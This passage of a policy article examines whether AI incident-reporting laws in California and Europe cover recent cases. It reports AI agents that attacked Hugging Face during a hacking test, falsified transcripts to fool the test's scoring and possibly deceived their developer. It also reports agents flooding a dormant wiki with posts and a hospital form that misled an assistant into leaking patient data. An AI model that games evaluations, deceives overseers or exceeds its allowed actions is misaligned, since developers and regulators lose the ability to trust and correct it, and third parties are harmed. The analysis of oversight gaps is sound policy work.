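- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
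- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, so only the category for deception could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined that category's conditions in July. The category has an exception for tests meant to provoke deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception arguably didn't excuse OpenAI. However, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived the company or simply used every means available, and it was even harder to show that the attack made a catastrophe materially more likely.

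Arnold, Llerena and the state official all gave their views before late August, when outside investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. That finding makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the falsification seems to have been meant to fool the test's scoring, and the condition about catastrophe must still be met.

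Europe's rules are somewhat broader, since a serious cybersecurity breach can count without any injury. They still don't cover misbehaviour that breaches nothing and does no measurable harm. The Next Web cites OpenAI agents that filled a dormant German wiki with about 18,000 posts, which fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Reporting under these laws depends mostly on the damage, although the reckless reasoning in a transcript may be just as informative when the agent fails or its target turns out to be worthless.

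The developer also makes the first judgement about whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff detect a possible incident, investigate it, and then analyse whether any law requires a report. A regulator can't disagree with that analysis if it never hears about the incident. OpenAI's September framework for disclosing incidents may help, but it is voluntary and OpenAI can change it.

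There are reasons to keep the reporting duty narrow. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Too many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to notice, and a company that has to report whatever it finds may search less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena take that last risk seriously and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments and permission to combine and anonymise reports. A company could also send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

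But they think the present threshold is far too high for a report that takes so little work. It also depends on whether the model was deceptive, which a regulator often can't tell without the information the report was supposed to provide. They would base the duty to report on what an incident reveals, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or a failed safeguard. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the wiki posts.

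California may expand AI incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to work on this in September 2026, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include wider reporting and independent testing but are not yet law. New Californian laws ordinarily take effect the following January.

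Even a broader version of these laws would probably not cover the hospital's failure, because they apply to the developers of the largest models and not to the clinics that use them. If the hospital is in the United States, health privacy rules already require it to tell the forty patients within 60 days that their appointments leaked, but no rule requires it to tell another hospital how the form misled the assistant.
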